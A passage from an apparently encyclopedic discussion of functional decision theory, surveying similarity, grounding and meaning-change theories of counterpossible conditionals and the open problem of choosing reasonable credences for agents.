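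Kocurek describes three families of theories that could supply counterpossibles for agents who do need them. Similarity theories add impossible worlds to the possible ones and evaluate a counterpossible by what is true in the nearest world where the supposition holds. Grounding theories extend causal graphs to facts that could not have been otherwise, so they are the closest to FDT's graphs. The third family, which Kocurek has helped to develop, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, someone interprets the symbols differently and works out what would then be true. Logicians are still adding to these theories, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

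The appeal to meaning also answers Schwarz's worry about probability. Suppose a theorist describes an agent who entertains "A and not A". If the agent's "not" differs in meaning from the theorist's, the theorist can give the agent's sentence a probability of 1 while giving a probability of 0 to the contradiction that the same words express in the theorist's own language. The probabilities then obey the usual rules. Demski instead points to logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. He says it has so far yielded only conditionals closer in spirit to EDT's than to those FDT needs.

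Kocurek's answer shows that the agent's credences can be coherent, but not which credences she should have. She can reinterpret the symbols in countless ways, and only some of them are reasonable for her decision problem. Kocurek says that which ones are reasonable depends on the context, and that the problem therefore remains. One suggestion is to let artificial agents learn from experience which graphs or similarity orderings give them the most utility in typical situations. But their designers would first have to choose how to score the agents, including whether to count the times when no blackmail letter arrives.
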